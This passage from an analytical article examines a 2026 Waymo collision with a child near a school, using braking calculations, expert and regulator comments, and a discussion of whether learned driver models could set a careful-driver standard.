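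Waymo's statement gives neither the response time nor the braking behind the 14 mph, but simple assumptions show what the figure implies. If a car travels at speed $v$, brakes at a constant rate $a$ after a delay $t_R$ and hits the child at speed $v_c$, the child was first visible at a distance of

$$d=v\,t_R+\frac{v^2-v_c^2}{2a}$$

If both the car and the human brake at 7 m/s² from 17 mph (7.6 m/s), slowing to 6 mph takes 3.6 m and slowing to 14 mph takes 1.3 m. On that assumption, the car began braking 2.3 m earlier, a lead of 0.3 s at 7.6 m/s. If the human's delay was 1.0 s, the child appeared 7.6 + 1.3 = 8.9 m ahead and the car's delay was 0.7 s. The table uses these illustrative values to compare other approach speeds.

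| Speed on approach | Delay before braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 1.0 s (attentive human) | Hits the child at 14 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.7 s (the car) | Hits the child at 6 mph |
| 15 mph | 1.0 s | Hits the child at 8 mph |
| 15 mph | 0.7 s | Stops 1.0 m short |
| 10 mph | 1.0 s | Stops 3.0 m short |

A human with the slower reaction who had already slowed to 10 mph needs only 5.9 m to stop, and so stops before reaching the child. This result hardly depends on the assumed delay. With a human delay of 0.7 s, the child would have appeared 6.6 m ahead, and a driver at 10 mph would have stopped in 4.6 m. The 14 mph figure is more sensitive to the delay. If the child appeared 8.9 m ahead and the human responded in 0.8 s instead of 1.0 s, the human would have hit the child at about 9 mph, which is one reason the choice of intercept matters.

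So the car does better than a human who approached at 17 mph but worse than one who approached at 10 mph. Whether the car meets the careful-driver standard depends on whether a careful driver would have slowed down, which the response model does not address.

A driver there had some reasons to slow down. NTSB reports that five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign, and that the child got out of the last vehicle and crossed in front of it, behind a large SUV. The speed limit at the collision site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. The car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) also mentions other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

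Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Axios' *Robot vs. human* that a careful, competent driver would have avoided a panic stop by driving differently in the drop-off traffic or taking another route. He pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, asked Waymo to release its video, which might show what the child was doing before she emerged.

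In Waymo's defense, Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit near schools, unlike many human drivers, and that a faster car would have caused a much more severe collision. This is a good argument that the car did better than many people would have. But the new UN rules use a careful driver as the standard, and the usual speed of traffic outside the school doesn't show how a careful driver would drive there.

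NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January 2026, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. It is examining the car's caution, its behaviour around school zones, whether the system keeps to posted limits, and what the car did after the impact. None of these topics concerns reaction time alone. NTSB said in its preliminary account of 3 March that all aspects of the crash were still under investigation, and neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December. In November, NHTSA opened a separate recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over their behaviour around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

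### Could a learned model be the standard?

A reference driver who slows near schools needs a rule for how much to slow, and no mechanistic model in use has one. A neural network trained on recordings of many attentive drivers could, in principle, estimate how fast they drive past a line of stopped cars outside a school at half past eight. It could also cover junctions, cyclists and bad weather, for which nobody has written a reference driver.

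But recordings of how people drive don't establish how carefully they should drive. Suppose half of drivers pass the school at more than 20 mph and the slowest tenth at less than 12 mph. The network can estimate both speeds, but a regulator has to decide which is careful. Training on all drivers would make average driving the standard, including the speeding.

A learned model is also weakest in emergencies, for which there are few recordings. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) fitted an existing driver model separately to each of 3,279 real lane changes, then put it in the same situations. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of them. Newer models do much better, but if a reference driver had even a small rate of unexplained crashes, a vehicle would be excused whenever it failed in the same situation as the reference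 driver.

A neural network's result would also be harder to dispute. A manufacturer whose vehicle fails under Regulation 157 can argue that 0.75 s is the wrong braking delay and present evidence. If the reference driver were a network, the manufacturer could only show that its output looks odd. Retraining the network would also change the standard, possibly in unintended ways. Jost and colleagues found that copies of one predictor differed on which neighbours mattered, which suggests that two equally accurate reference drivers could lead to different verdicts on the same crash.

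Learned models can still contribute part of the standard, because in Engström and colleagues' framework a trained predictor can supply the expectations from which surprise is computed. Surprise is commonly measured as $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the driver gave to an event beforehand. If a child runs out, the surprise is 3.0 for a driver who thought there was a 5% chance of it and 1.2 for one who thought there was a 30% chance. The second driver had good reason to slow down earlier, so a reference driver that combined these expectations with a rule for choosing speed would start to cover what Koopman describes.

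At present, the most defensible option is probably to model the driver's response mechanistically, with a published delay and braking level, and to use recordings to set the driver's approach. A regulator could measure how attentive drivers behave near schools, choose a percentile openly and publish the resulting speeds as a table. In Santa Monica, such a table would have given investigators a speed to compare with 17 mph. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), which Engström co-wrote, proposes a broader framing of good driving for humans and automated vehicles, so the idea that a standard should cover more than collision avoidance has support at Waymo too.
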